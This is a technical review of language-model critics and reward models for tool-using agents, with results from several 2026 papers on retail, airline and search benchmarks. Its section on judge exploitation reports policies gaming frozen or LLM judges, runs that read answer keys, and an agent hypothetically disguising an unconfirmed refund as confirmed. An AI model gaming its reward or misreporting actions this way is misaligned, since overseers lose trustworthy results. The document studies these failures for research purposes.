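ECHO beat GRPO in all eight comparisons, but training took 11% to 25% longer. Late in training, a second WebShop attempt improved the score by 7.5 points with a critique and by 0.2 without one, so retrying alone doesn't explain the gain. Part of that difference may come from the scoring information, which the critic receives and can pass on.

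ECHO's critic could not replace CAST's in the shop because it needs the final score, which doesn't exist yet at step 14. It is also prompted to give one or two general suggestions without mentioning details of the attempt. It could advise the agent to confirm refunds in future, but not stop the lamp refund.

ECHO trains its policy with the critiques still in context, which should make the policy dependent on them if Lin and colleagues are right. Li and colleagues say that they followed each benchmark's official evaluation, so the policy was presumably tested without the critic. If so, what a policy learns from advice as general as ECHO's may carry over to acting without critiques, even without any correction.

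### Does a frozen critic really go stale?

Li and colleagues tested whether the policy's mistakes change during training. They collected failed attempts on the same held-out tasks from early, middle and late versions of the policy, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a short diagnosis of each. They converted the diagnoses into vectors and plotted them in two dimensions. The clusters of failures moved clearly from phase to phase on WebShop and DeepSearch, while those on ALFWorld and SciWorld overlapped more.

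Such maps can distort distances, so they are weak evidence of how far the mistakes moved. They also fit poorly with the results of the frozen-critic test. Freezing the critic lowered performance by far the most on SciWorld, by 14.3 points for the smaller model and 13.4 for the larger, but the failures shifted less clearly there than in WebShop.

The frozen-critic test is hard to interpret because the frozen critic seems to have been the original model, which had never trained as a critic. Its poor results could mean that it went stale or that it was never very good. The WebShop training curve does suggest staleness, since the frozen critic looked strong at first and fell behind later. Freezing ECHO's trained critic halfway through training would separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such run.

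The change in the critiques during training is more persuasive evidence. In WebShop, the share of critiques that gave only broad guidance fell from 62% early in training to 9% late, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. SciWorld showed the same pattern. A critic that kept giving early-stage advice would probably have helped less, since the later policy could already operate the shop. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also found that critics updated along with the policy did better than static ones in creative writing and research tasks. Its 8-billion-parameter critic outperformed a frozen one with 120 billion parameters.

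A frozen judge can remain useful as the policy changes, though. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen numerical critic as the policy's only reward, and the critic's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones showed no significant decline over 310 training steps. The exception was a policy that had almost stopped finishing its answers, which was unlike anything the critic had seen. Judgments of right and wrong may stay useful longer than advice. A rule against unconfirmed refunds applies to every version of the policy, but a tip about finding the right menu helps only until the policy has learned it.

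### Satisfying the critic instead of the task

A critic that isn't updated as the policy changes becomes more dangerous when its score is the reward. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), the score from a frozen numerical critic rose from about 3 to over 80 during training, while true success on the same problems fell from 78% to 0%. Updating the critic after every change to the policy prevented this collapse. The collapse may have been unusually fast because the training method adjusts the policy directly along the critic's gradients.

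Policies also exploit judges that are language models. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models only prompted to judge mathematics are easy to exploit with reinforcement learning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a policy against a weaker judge, and the policy quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. Adding a critic that argued against the policy's answers kept the judge reliable for longer. But without limits on the policy and the critic, the critic also tended to exploit the judge.

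The amount of error in the judge matters. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracked both the share of answers that the verifier accepted, p, and the share that were accepted and correct,

p_G = p(1 − q)

where q is the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. When q started at 0.5, acceptance rose while correctness fell. When it started at 0.1, both rose for as long as the experiment ran. A slightly unreliable judge may therefore do more good than harm, at least for a while.

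The harm from a flaw in the judge also depends on the policy, because training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026). Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the paper's base policy fell into any of 14 known families of exploits. The paper proposes measuring beforehand how often the policy produces a pattern and how the judge rewards it, since testing the judge alone can't show which weaknesses a policy will exploit.

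Explanations can be gamed as well as answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser that raised its score from a judge of rationales by adding words the judge favoured, with no real improvement. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes closest to the case of critics. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to give reasons for decisions under written rules, using seven verifiers that each had a different defect. An exact program checked the same reasons throughout, showing how the reward diverged from their actual correctness. The danger, as the title suggests, is verifiers that approve too easily.

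None of these experiments involves a critic of an agent's actions, so nobody has shown how easily a tool-using agent would learn to exploit one. But an agent rewarded only for valid actions could keep asking the customer questions and never process the return. It could also learn to write messages that make an unconfirmed refund look confirmed.

ICRL, RGPO, ProCeedRL and ECHO avoid this reward. They reward the policy for the task's outcome, and the critic or hint only influences which attempts the policy makes. If a bad critique leads the agent to refund the lamp, the attempt still scores 0. Other designs include the critic's judgements in the reward. *RLAnything* (2026) adds judgements of single steps to the outcome reward, and CriticSearch, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes it, turns a frozen critic's assessments of each turn into rewards.

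Keeping the outcome as the reward protects the policy only to the extent that the grader is reliable. τ-bench's grader can miss an unconfirmed refund, and Li and colleagues warn that ECHO's critic and policy could both learn to exploit a flawed scorer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports scores of 100% on six test suites for runs that read the answer key, compared with 35% to 89% for runs that did not.

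### Natural Language Actor-Critic

In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC), Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the numerical value function of classical reinforcement learning with a critic that evaluates actions in words. The policy learns from those words instead of directly from a reward. Numerical value functions have trouble with long tasks. *From Outcomes to Steps* found that PPO's value function did little better than chance at choosing the better of two actions far from the end of a task.

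Given a situation s_t and an action a_t, NLAC's critic first writes a short description d_t of what will probably happen next and how the task will end. It then uses this description to write a critique of the action. The same language model serves as both the policy and the critic, with different prompts.

The predictions improve through a version of the Bellman backup, the standard way of learning values from single steps. In its numerical form, the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation and action. NLAC does the same with text:

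1. It takes one stored step, consisting of s_t, a_t, the reward r_t and the next situation s_{t+1}.
2. A slowly changing copy of the model predicts the future from s_{t+1}, giving d_{t+1}.
3. The copy combines r_t, s_{t+1} and d_{t+1} into a single description, with more emphasis on the immediate next situation.
4. Training makes the critic more likely to write that description when it sees only s_t and a_t.

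For the lamp refund, the stored next situation shows that the refund went through. From there, the copy might predict that the customer will object and the task will fail. The critic then learns to predict, before the refund runs, that it will go through, the customer will object and the task will fail. Repeated updates carry information about how tasks end back to earlier steps, one step at a time. Because each update needs only a single step, the critic can learn from attempts by earlier versions of the policy, which GRPO normally discards.

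To update the policy, NLAC has it propose an action, writes a critique and uses the critique to produce a revised action a_t^r. It then minimises

L = −log π(a_t^r | s_t)

The critique isn't part of s_t, so the policy learns to make the revised choice without it, much as in RGPO. But NLAC doesn't check the revision against a reward. The task's outcome affects the policy only through the critic's predictions, so if the critic predicts a failure that would never happen, the policy learns to avoid an action that was fine.

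A retail example shows how these predictions can help. A customer asked for "a couple of exchanges", and the agent was about to modify an order after discussing only one item. The critique predicted that a second modification would fail, because the rules allow only one. In its revised action, the agent asked the customer whether anything else needed changing. CAST's critic does not explicitly model such consequences.

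Hong and colleagues trained two models on 2,500 retail scenarios and tested them on 500 new retail scenarios and 500 airline ones. NLRL, an earlier method that also expresses values in words, puts several complete attempts into the prompt instead of learning to predict them. Success rates are in per cent:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, retail | Qwen2.5-7B, airline | QwQ-32B, retail | QwQ-32B, airline |
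|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection fine-tuning | 21 | 13 | 35 | 29 |
| PPO | 31 | 14 | 52 | 41 |
| GRPO | 32 | 11 | 49 | 39 |
| NLRL | 25 | 16 | 44 | 31 |
| NLAC, choosing among four actions | 29 | 19 | 51 | 36 |
| NLAC | 42 | 22 | 56 | 43 |

The smaller NLAC model scored 10 points higher than GRPO on retail tasks, while the larger one scored 4 points higher than PPO, its best competitor. GPT-5 without extra training scored 44% on retail; the smaller NLAC model came close to that score, and the larger one surpassed it.

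Revising an action worked much better than sampling four and keeping the one with the most favourable critique. The sampled actions were probably too alike, whereas a critique can suggest an action the policy would not have tried. NLRL's critiques were almost always positive, so they gave its policy little to improve.

NLAC had no clear advantage on difficult mathematics problems, which take a single step. The larger model scored 72.7% with NLAC and 73.4% with PPO. This fits the claim that NLAC helps by predicting later events, since a single-step problem has no later events to predict.

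All the trained methods received the same number of updates, but not necessarily the same amount of computation, because NLAC has to write a prediction, a critique and a revision for its updates. Hong and colleagues prove that the critiques can recover the true numerical values, but the proof assumes that combining two descriptions in words behaves like adding numbers inside the model. They also acknowledge that NLAC depends on the original model's ability to predict plausible futures and correct its own actions, which could fail on more complicated tasks.

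## Trained critics, prompted critics and the cost of false alarms

Training a critic takes thousands of annotated actions or many repeated attempts at the same tasks. A developer could skip that work by writing a page of instructions and having a capable general model check the agent's actions. Whether this is good enough depends largely on false alarms, which are valid actions that a critic marks as invalid.

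### The case for prompting

A developer can use a prompted critic as soon as they've written the prompt. If the critic keeps making the same mistake, they can add a sentence to the prompt, and when a better general model appears, they can switch to it. To improve on a trained critic, the developer has to train another.

Prompting produced its best result in coding. When Gandhi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 advise Qwen3-32B on SWE-Bench Verified, the share of problems the agent solved rose from 8.8% to 26.8%. This 18-point gain is larger than any their small trained critics achieved with the six agents. Opus 4.6 is much better at programming than Qwen3-32B, so its advice could help a lot.

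Better instructions can also reduce a common kind of false alarm. In *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026), GPT-4o called tools and a second model reviewed each call before it ran. When the reviewer was also GPT-4o, it kept rejecting valid calls as incomplete because they had no results yet. This caused needless rounds of review in 23% of cases. The figure fell to 8% after the researchers told the reviewer that a tool call by itself is a complete response. With GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, automatically rewriting the prompt raised accuracy by another 1.5 points on requests that needed a tool and 2.8 points on requests that no tool could meet.

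But the effect of a new prompt is hard to predict. On τ²-Bench, the original reviewer raised the agent's average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. All the gain came from telecom tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%, while retail and airline scores fell slightly. When Ta and colleagues wrote a new prompt specifically for τ²-Bench, the average fell to 52.9%.

### CAST's comparison with GPT-4.1

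Saeidi and colleagues compared prompted and trained critics by keeping the agent fixed. The agent was always Qwen3-32B, and all the critics received the same instructions. The table gives averages over retail, airline, telecom and telehealth tasks, in per cent:

| Critic | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 22.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 24.1 | 3.4 |
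| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 17.9 | 6.3 |
| CAST 4B, trained | 31.8 | 15.9 |
| CAST 8B, trained | 30.4 | 19.5 |

All three prompted critics made the agent worse. The trained ones left its average success rate about the same but made it more consistent.

The main reason seems to be false alarms. Of all the actions that GPT-4.1 judged, 46.8% were valid actions that it flagged as wrong, and 24.0% were valid actions that it approved. The share of valid actions that it flagged is therefore

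46.8 / (46.8 + 24.0) ≈ 66%

The same calculation gives 13.6 / (13.6 + 62.2), or about 18%, for the 4B critic and 15% for the 8B critic. At these rates, GPT-4.1 would object to about 19 of the 29 valid actions in the 30-action shop conversation, and the 4B critic would object to about five.

The trained critics caught many more hallucinations than GPT-4.1, but were only about as good at catching broken rules and wrong tools. When a trained critic flagged a faulty action, the agent corrected it in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of error, substantially more often than when GPT-4.1 flagged one. These rates cover only faulty actions, so they don't show how often the agent replaced a good action with a bad one after a false alarm.

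Saeidi and colleagues do not explain how they decided which actions were really valid. If they used the same annotating models that produced the training data, the trained critics had an advantage, because they had been trained to reproduce those models' judgments.

The results for single domains also support training less strongly than the averages do. The 4B critic's gain in pass^4 comes almost entirely from telehealth, where the score rose from 6% to 25%. Telehealth has only 20 tasks, so the agent went from solving about one of them every time to solving about five. On retail tasks, pass^4 rose from 8.2% to 10.0%, and on telecom tasks it stayed at 16.7%.

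On airline tasks, the agent's pass^4 was 16.0% with GPT-4.1 as the critic, 12.0% with either trained critic and 15.2% with no critic. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the trained critics is only two of the 50 tasks, but it may reflect that CAST's critics had trained only on retail conversations.

The 8B critic's results are hard to trust because nearly all its scores with Qwen3-32B in the paper's detailed tables are identical to its scores with CAST's own 8B policy. Two such different agents are unlikely to produce the same numbers across four domains, so someone probably copied one set of rows into the wrong table. The 4B results don't have this problem.

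A simpler change, switching the agent to its built-in format for calling tools, also raised its consistency more than the 4B critic did. The 11.5% without a critic comes from runs in which Qwen3-32B wrote a line of reasoning before each action. With the built-in format, its pass^4 was 35.0% on telehealth and averaged 19.2% over the four domains. FAMA, which supports Qwen3-32B with prompted helper models, averaged 20.1%. Both averages are higher than the 15.9% with the trained 4B critic. A developer should therefore try other ways of running the agent before training a critic for it.

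The experiment is good evidence that a general model with a generic prompt can raise far too many false alarms, and that training can fix this. It is weaker evidence that training is the only fix, because nobody tuned GPT-4.1's prompt to reduce false alarms, whereas Ta and colleagues did this for their reviewer. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, and prompted critics should improve with each new model.

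### A newer model as the prompted critic

Polezhaev and colleagues ran a more recent test, in which they compared Caddie's trained 4B critics with a prompted Kimi K3, a much larger model from 2026. They also included an untrained Qwen3-4B with a prompt alone. The MuSiQue rows use the supplied passages and a critic trained on them. The DeepDive, retail and airline rows use the critic trained on Wikipedia searches. Success rates are in per cent:

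| Agent | Task | No critic | Prompted Qwen3-4B | Prompted Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MuSiQue | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MuSiQue | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | MuSiQue | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | MuSiQue | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 23.8 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | DeepDive | 27.0 | 28.9 | 27.3 | 34.4 |
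| Qwen3-4B | Retail | 44.7 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Airline | 31.3 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepDive | 48.8 | 46.1 | 41.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Retail | 50.3 | 53.8 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Airline | 74.4 | 74.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

Kimi K3's advice was unreliable. It raised the larger agent's success rate on retail tasks from 50.3% to 59.7%, slightly more than Caddie did, but lowered the same agent's success rate on airline tasks from 74.4% to 62.5%. On MuSiQue, it helped the two weaker agents and hurt the two stronger ones, including Kimi K3 itself, which did 8 points worse when a second copy advised it. The retail and airline sets contain only 40 and 20 tasks, so a few tasks could account for some of these changes.

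A strong model therefore isn't necessarily a good critic. Caddie's critic had learned which advice succeeds under MuSiQue's strict grader, while Kimi K3 had only a short prompt. Yang and colleagues also found their trained critic more useful than a prompted GPT-4o.

Caddie's critics give advice without a verdict, so nobody can count their false alarms directly, but unnecessary advice can do similar damage. In one DeepDive task, the agent had already found the title of the right paper when the prompted Qwen3-4B critic told it to check a co-author's university. The agent spent the rest of its budget on that search and never submitted a valid answer. In an airline task, the Kimi K3 critic instead told the agent to act too soon. The customer wanted the cheapest route, but the critic told the agent to book a $216 connection immediately, without asking again, when another route cost $207.

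Training doesn't always prevent such problems. Polezhaev and colleagues also tested Agent-RRM, an evaluator trained on a teacher model's critiques and scores. It lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate to 49.4% on airline tasks, a larger drop than Kimi K3 caused, and to 44.1% on retail tasks. In one retail conversation, it praised the agent's earlier work on an exchange, although the customer had since decided to cancel the order. This is consistent with the argument for training critics on the results of their advice.

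### Why accuracy is not enough

A critic can predict failures well and still lower the agent's success rate. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, compare runs with and without a critic on the same tasks. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails alone. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that turn into successes with the critic, and the disruption rate d is the share of the agent's successes that turn into failures. Then

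change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The first term is the share of all tasks that the critic rescues, and the second is the share that it spoils. The critic helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

In a trial on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time without a critic. The recovery rate was 0.12 and the disruption rate 0.56, which gives

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045

Success rose by about 4.5 points even though more than half of the agent's successes became failures, because there were so few successes to lose. The break-even failure rate is 0.56/0.68, or 82%. If an agent with the same r and d failed only 40% of its tasks, the result would be

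0.40 × 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.048 − 0.336 = −0.288

or a loss of 29 points.

The second calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because r and d also depend on luck. For example, if an agent has an 11% chance of success on every task and the critic does nothing, two runs would give r = 0.11 and d = 0.89, since the agent will usually fail the second time at a task it solved the first time. The formula correctly gives a change of zero at p = 0.89, but with the same rates at p = 0.40 it would predict a loss of 49 points, even though the critic does nothing. A developer therefore has to measure r and d again for each new agent and set of tasks. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a trial on 50 to 100 tasks before using any critic.

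The formula also gives a minimum for the damage in CAST's experiment. GPT-4.1 lowered the agent's pass^1 from 31.7% to 22.8%, so it must have spoiled at least 8.9/31.7, or 28%, of the successful attempts, and more if it rescued any failing ones.

The better the agent, the higher the ratio of r to d a critic needs to break even. The ratio is 1.5 when the agent fails 40% of the time and 19 when it fails 5% of the time. The same critic may therefore help a weaker agent and harm a better one.

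A summary ratio can hide this. Ta and colleagues report that their best reviewer with a hand-written prompt, o3-mini, corrected 36.8% of the agent's wrong responses and spoiled 11.7% of the right ones, a ratio of about three to one. But the agent was already right about 91% of the time on requests that needed a tool. With those figures, the formula gives

0.09 × 0.368 − 0.91 × 0.117 = −0.073

or a loss of 7 points. The researchers measured a gain of about one point, so at least one of the two rates probably has a different base from the one they describe. Either way, a ratio above one doesn't show that a reviewer helps.

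### A critic that cost an agent 26 points

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic, with 0.6 billion parameters, to estimate the chance that an agent's run will fail. They trained it on steps from question-answering runs, labelling each step with the outcome of the whole run. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, which means that it gives a random step from a failed run a higher risk than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time.

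When the estimated risk passed 60%, the system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. It could step in up to three times per task. The tasks came from ALFWorld, GAIA and HotPotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts. Success rates are in per cent:

| Agent | Task | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
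| Qwen3-8B | HotPotQA | 57.0 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | HotPotQA | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | HotPotQA | 64.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GAIA | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | GAIA | 34.4 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | GAIA | 46.7 | 13.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | ALFWorld | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | ALFWorld | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points on HotPotQA when the system undid its actions. The share of its runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, because the agent used up its steps on retries. The critic was less accurate for this agent than for the others, with an AUROC of 0.90, but that difference is small compared with the loss. For Qwen3-8B, the critic had an AUROC of 0.98 and still made the agent slightly worse on HotPotQA.

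The damage on HotPotQA came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 1974 straight away. After three interventions, it had searched at length and changed its answer to 2004. The researchers suggest not letting a critic intervene before the third step, which recovers two or three points.

Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. When the researchers took the better of two Qwen3-8B runs for each HotPotQA question, success rose from 57% to 68%. If both were ordinary runs, about 11 questions in 100 would change from success to failure between one run and the next even without a critic. In one of the runs with the critic, the researchers counted 11 such changes and seven from failure to success. MiniMax's 26-point loss is much too large to explain this way. However, the paper separately counts 61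 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which doesn't fit a loss of that size, so the success rates are the safer evidence.

Better predictions would not have helped much. Qwen3-8B had a success rate of 51% with the critic and 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random steps. The researchers estimated that intervening only on runs that were going to fail would raise success by 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent, which is less than the 7 to 11 points from running each task twice and always picking the better result.

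### Would reasons have prevented the damage?

One objection is that this critic didn't explain what was wrong with the action. It only warned the agent that the action might lead to failure and asked it to reconsider. If a critic wrote "the customer has not agreed to this refund", the agent would know what to fix and might keep the rest of its plan.

Vasudev and colleagues tried to answer this by replacing the warning with a short explanation based on the task and the flagged action. Qwen3-8B's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% with the plain warning to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone. MiniMax-M2.1's success fell from 36.7% to 24.7%, so more text can make an unnecessary interruption more disruptive.

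The test is only a partial answer, because the agent's own model wrote the explanations. That model had to justify alarms raised by another model that gave no reasons, so it had to invent a fault whenever an alarm was false. It may also have had trouble explaining real faults in its own work. CAST's critics form their own objections from the rules and the conversation, and the agent's correction rate of 82% to 88% suggests that such objections are useful when correct.

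The two kinds of critic also differ in what they judge. CAST's critics judge the action itself, whereas the one in this experiment was trained to treat every step of a failed run as a failure, including the correct steps. It can learn to recognise an agent in trouble without learning which action caused the trouble, so undoing the latest action may remove a good one. The objection is therefore partly right, and the 26-point loss doesn't predict the effect of critics that explain themselves. But a false alarm with a clear explanation could still persuade an agent to abandon a good plan.

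### Checking only the actions that matter

Consulting the critic less often can also reduce false alarms. *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a strong commercial agent, Claude Sonnet 4, with a small open critic. The design is asymmetric because the developer can train the critic but not the agent. The premise is that checking an action is easier than choosing one, so a smaller model may be good enough to check.

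In τ-bench, the critic reads only proposals that would change the database, such as a cancellation or a refund. It compares the proposal with the shop's rules and the conversation, then approves it or writes advice. The agent can revise its proposal once, and the result goes ahead without a second check. This limits the exchange to one round, but an agent that ignores a correct objection can still issue the refund.

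Checking only the actions that change the database could greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose four of the thirty actions in the shop conversation change the database, and three of those four are valid. If CAST's 4B critic read only those four and kept its false-alarm rate of 18%, it would raise about one false alarm in every two conversations, instead of about five in each. It would still check the lamp refund, and the faults it missed would mainly be in messages and lookups, where they usually do less damage.

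Jiang and colleagues also ask the critic to look for valid requests that the agent wrongly refuses. In one retail conversation, a customer's order cost $1,166.98, but the card had only $1,131 left. The agent said it couldn't remove individual items and suggested cancelling the whole order. The critic told it to look for cheaper versions of the same products, and the agent brought the total down to $1,130.85. The agent's proposal was a message, so the critic apparently reads more than the database changes the paper describes.

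The researchers tested several critics with the same agent. The figures are success rates in per cent for τ-bench, and average scores out of 100 for UserBench, a travel-planning test in which the agent has to discover the customer's preferences:

| Critic | Retail | Airline | UserBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 50.4 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 72.7 | 49.2 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 72.2 | 52.8 | 35.6 |
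| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 73.6 | 52.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 76.5 | 54.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 76.5 | 54.4 | 41.8 |

Prompted critics nearly always helped, unlike in CAST's experiment. The agent was stronger and the critic had fewer chances to object, but the prompts and models also differed, so we can't attribute all of the difference to the design. The agent fails about 30% of retail tasks by itself, so by the formula, a critic has to recover failures at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils successes to help. All five critics did. The airline gains of 2 to 4 points may be partly luck, since there were only 50 tasks with five attempts at each.

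Claude Sonnet 4 was a worse critic of its own actions than the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Kimi K3 also gave itself bad advice on MuSiQue. A model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, but neither paper tests this explanation.

Training the 8B critic added about 3 points on retail tasks and nearly 4 on UserBench. On τ-bench, the trained 8B critic was no better than the untrained 32B one, so the benefit of training there was being able to do the same job with a model a quarter of the size. On UserBench, where the rules are the customer's unstated preferences, the trained 8B critic was better than the untrained 32B one.

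The training examples came from tasks that the agent failed at least twice in five attempts. The untrained critic worked with the agent on these tasks, and the researchers kept the successful conversations in which the critic had objected at least once. The critic then learned to reproduce its own comments from those conversations. In the retail data, 78% of the comments were approvals, which should help keep the critic from objecting too often. But if the critic raised a false alarm and the agent succeeded anyway, the false alarm stayed in the training data as a good example.

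### Tokens, time and money

The gain from a strong prompted critic can be expensive. Gandhi and colleagues paid $0.28 per coding problem with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, compared with $0.05 for Qwen3-32B alone. The cost per solved problem was about $1.04 with the critic and $0.57 without it. A small trained critic can save money if it helps the agent finish sooner. For GPT-OSS-20B, such a critic reduced the total cost per problem from $0.07 to $0.03.

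When a critic checks every action, the agent's extra attempts can take more computation than the checks. Computation per token is roughly proportional to model size, so a critic with 4 billion parameters that reads the same text as a 32-billion-parameter agent adds about an eighth to the computation the agent uses for reading. In CAST's experiment, false alarms alone would cause about 47 extra attempts per 100 judged actions with GPT-4.1 as the critic, and about 14 with the 4B critic. Each attempt must process a long conversation, although reusing stored computation from the previous attempt can reduce the work.

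Saeidi and colleagues report that their system uses more tokens and time than an agent alone, and about as much as other systems with helper models. They also tested limits of two to five revisions for each rejected action. Token use rose with each increase in the limit, but Qwen3-32B was most consistent with a limit of three and CAST's 4B policy with a limit of four. Setting the limit as high as the budget allows may therefore cost more and make the agent less reliable.

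Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their critic adds cost and delay but measure neither. If the critic checks only four of the thirty actions, it adds four calls to a small model and at most four revisions by the agent. Checking every action would take thirty critic calls. The customer would notice a delay only before an order changes, when a few extra seconds are easiest to justify.

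## Written critiques compared with numerical rewards

A critic that writes takes much more compute to run than a judge that returns only a number. Numerical judges are also older, and they can rank an agent's proposed actions or supply the reward that trains it. The extra compute is therefore worthwhile only if the agent, or its training, can use the critic's text in ways it couldn't use a score.

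### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model reads a whole trajectory and estimates the chance that it succeeded. Its training needs nothing beyond the outcome label Y. If r is the model's estimate, training minimises

L = −[Y log r + (1 − Y) log(1 − r)]

On average, this loss is lowest when r equals the true chance of success.

A process reward model gives a score r_t to every step, and its loss adds up the same expression over the steps, with a label y_t for each:

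L = −Σ_t [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)]

In mathematics, y_t usually records whether the step is correct. But as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out, the kind of model and the kind of label are separate choices. A developer can use labels on whole trajectories to train a model that scores every step, for example by copying Y to each step. Vasudev and colleagues copied Y this way to train the critic that lowered an agent's performance by 26 points.

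*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. One model learned from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate human solutions step by step. An outcome reward model then chose among 96 solutions from each. The two models got similar shares of the answers wrong, 16.6% and 14.8%. But when human raters checked solutions with the right answer, they found a wrong step in 12.4% from the first model and 4.4% from the second. The raters disagreed often enough to leave both figures uncertain.

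The study also found, surprisingly, that reward models trained only on final answers agreed more closely with human labels of single steps than with the final-answer labels themselves. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their school-level word problems. The result may well not hold in customer service, where about half of the steps in a failed conversation are right.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels of single steps in solutions to competition problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, which they estimate made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Given many solutions to each test problem, the finished process reward model chose a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it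 chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also trained smaller ones on identical solutions. The models trained on step labels still did better with every amount of data they tried. The researchers used the scores only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

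### Estimating a step's value by repeated rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labellers with computation. Its method values a step by how often a model reaches the right answer from there.

Suppose a developer wants to value step 13 of the shop conversation, in which the agent reads the customer's orders. They restore the conversation to the moment after that step and let the agent finish it eight times. If six attempts succeed, the estimate is

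6/8 = 0.75

Math-Shepherd calls this the soft estimate. Its hard estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 here. After the lamp refund at step 14, all eight attempts would fail, so both estimates would be 0.

Both estimates are rough with eight attempts. The soft estimate has a standard error of about 0.15. The hard estimate is often too high, since a step from which the agent succeeds only 10% of the time still gets a 1 in 57% of cases. Math-Shepherd used hard labels because they fit into ordinary language-model training. Neither estimate measures validity, since the correct change of address after the lamp refund would still get a 0.

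The scores worked well as rewards. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model solved 28.6% of competition problems before reinforcement learning, 31.3% after training with an outcome reward model and 33.0% after training with a reward at each step. But labelling takes a lot of computation. Running eight continuations after each of the first 29 actions of the shop conversation would take about 3,500 more actions, as many as in 116 complete conversations.

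### Judges that reason before they score

A generative verifier writes out its reasons and then gives a score. In the version by Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, a language model writes a rationale e, reads the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and assigns a probability to the word "Yes". The score is the average of that probability over K = 32 separate rationales:

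r = (1/K) Σ_k p(Yes | x, y, e_k)

where x is the problem and y is the proposed solution. Averaging reduces the damage from any single bad rationale.

One of their examples shows what the reasoning can add. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, and a solution gives the price of the pair as $8 because it misses the word "each". A verifier that only outputs a score gave this wrong solution 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the pair should cost $16 and gave the solution 0.0015. The researchers chose the example, but their broader results agree with it. Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 93.4% of school-level word problems when a generative verifier chose among its answers, up from 73%. Generative verifiers also did better than purely numerical ones.

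The verifier's training resembles that of CAST's critic. A model wrote rationales with access to a reference solution, and the researchers kept those that led to the right verdict. The verifier then learned to write them without the reference.

A generative verifier writes a rationale only to make its score more accurate, and the agent never reads it. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) similarly uses a model that reasons at length before it chooses between two responses. One can therefore accept that judges should reason in words and still doubt that agents gain much from reading that reasoning.

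### AgentPRM: promise and progress

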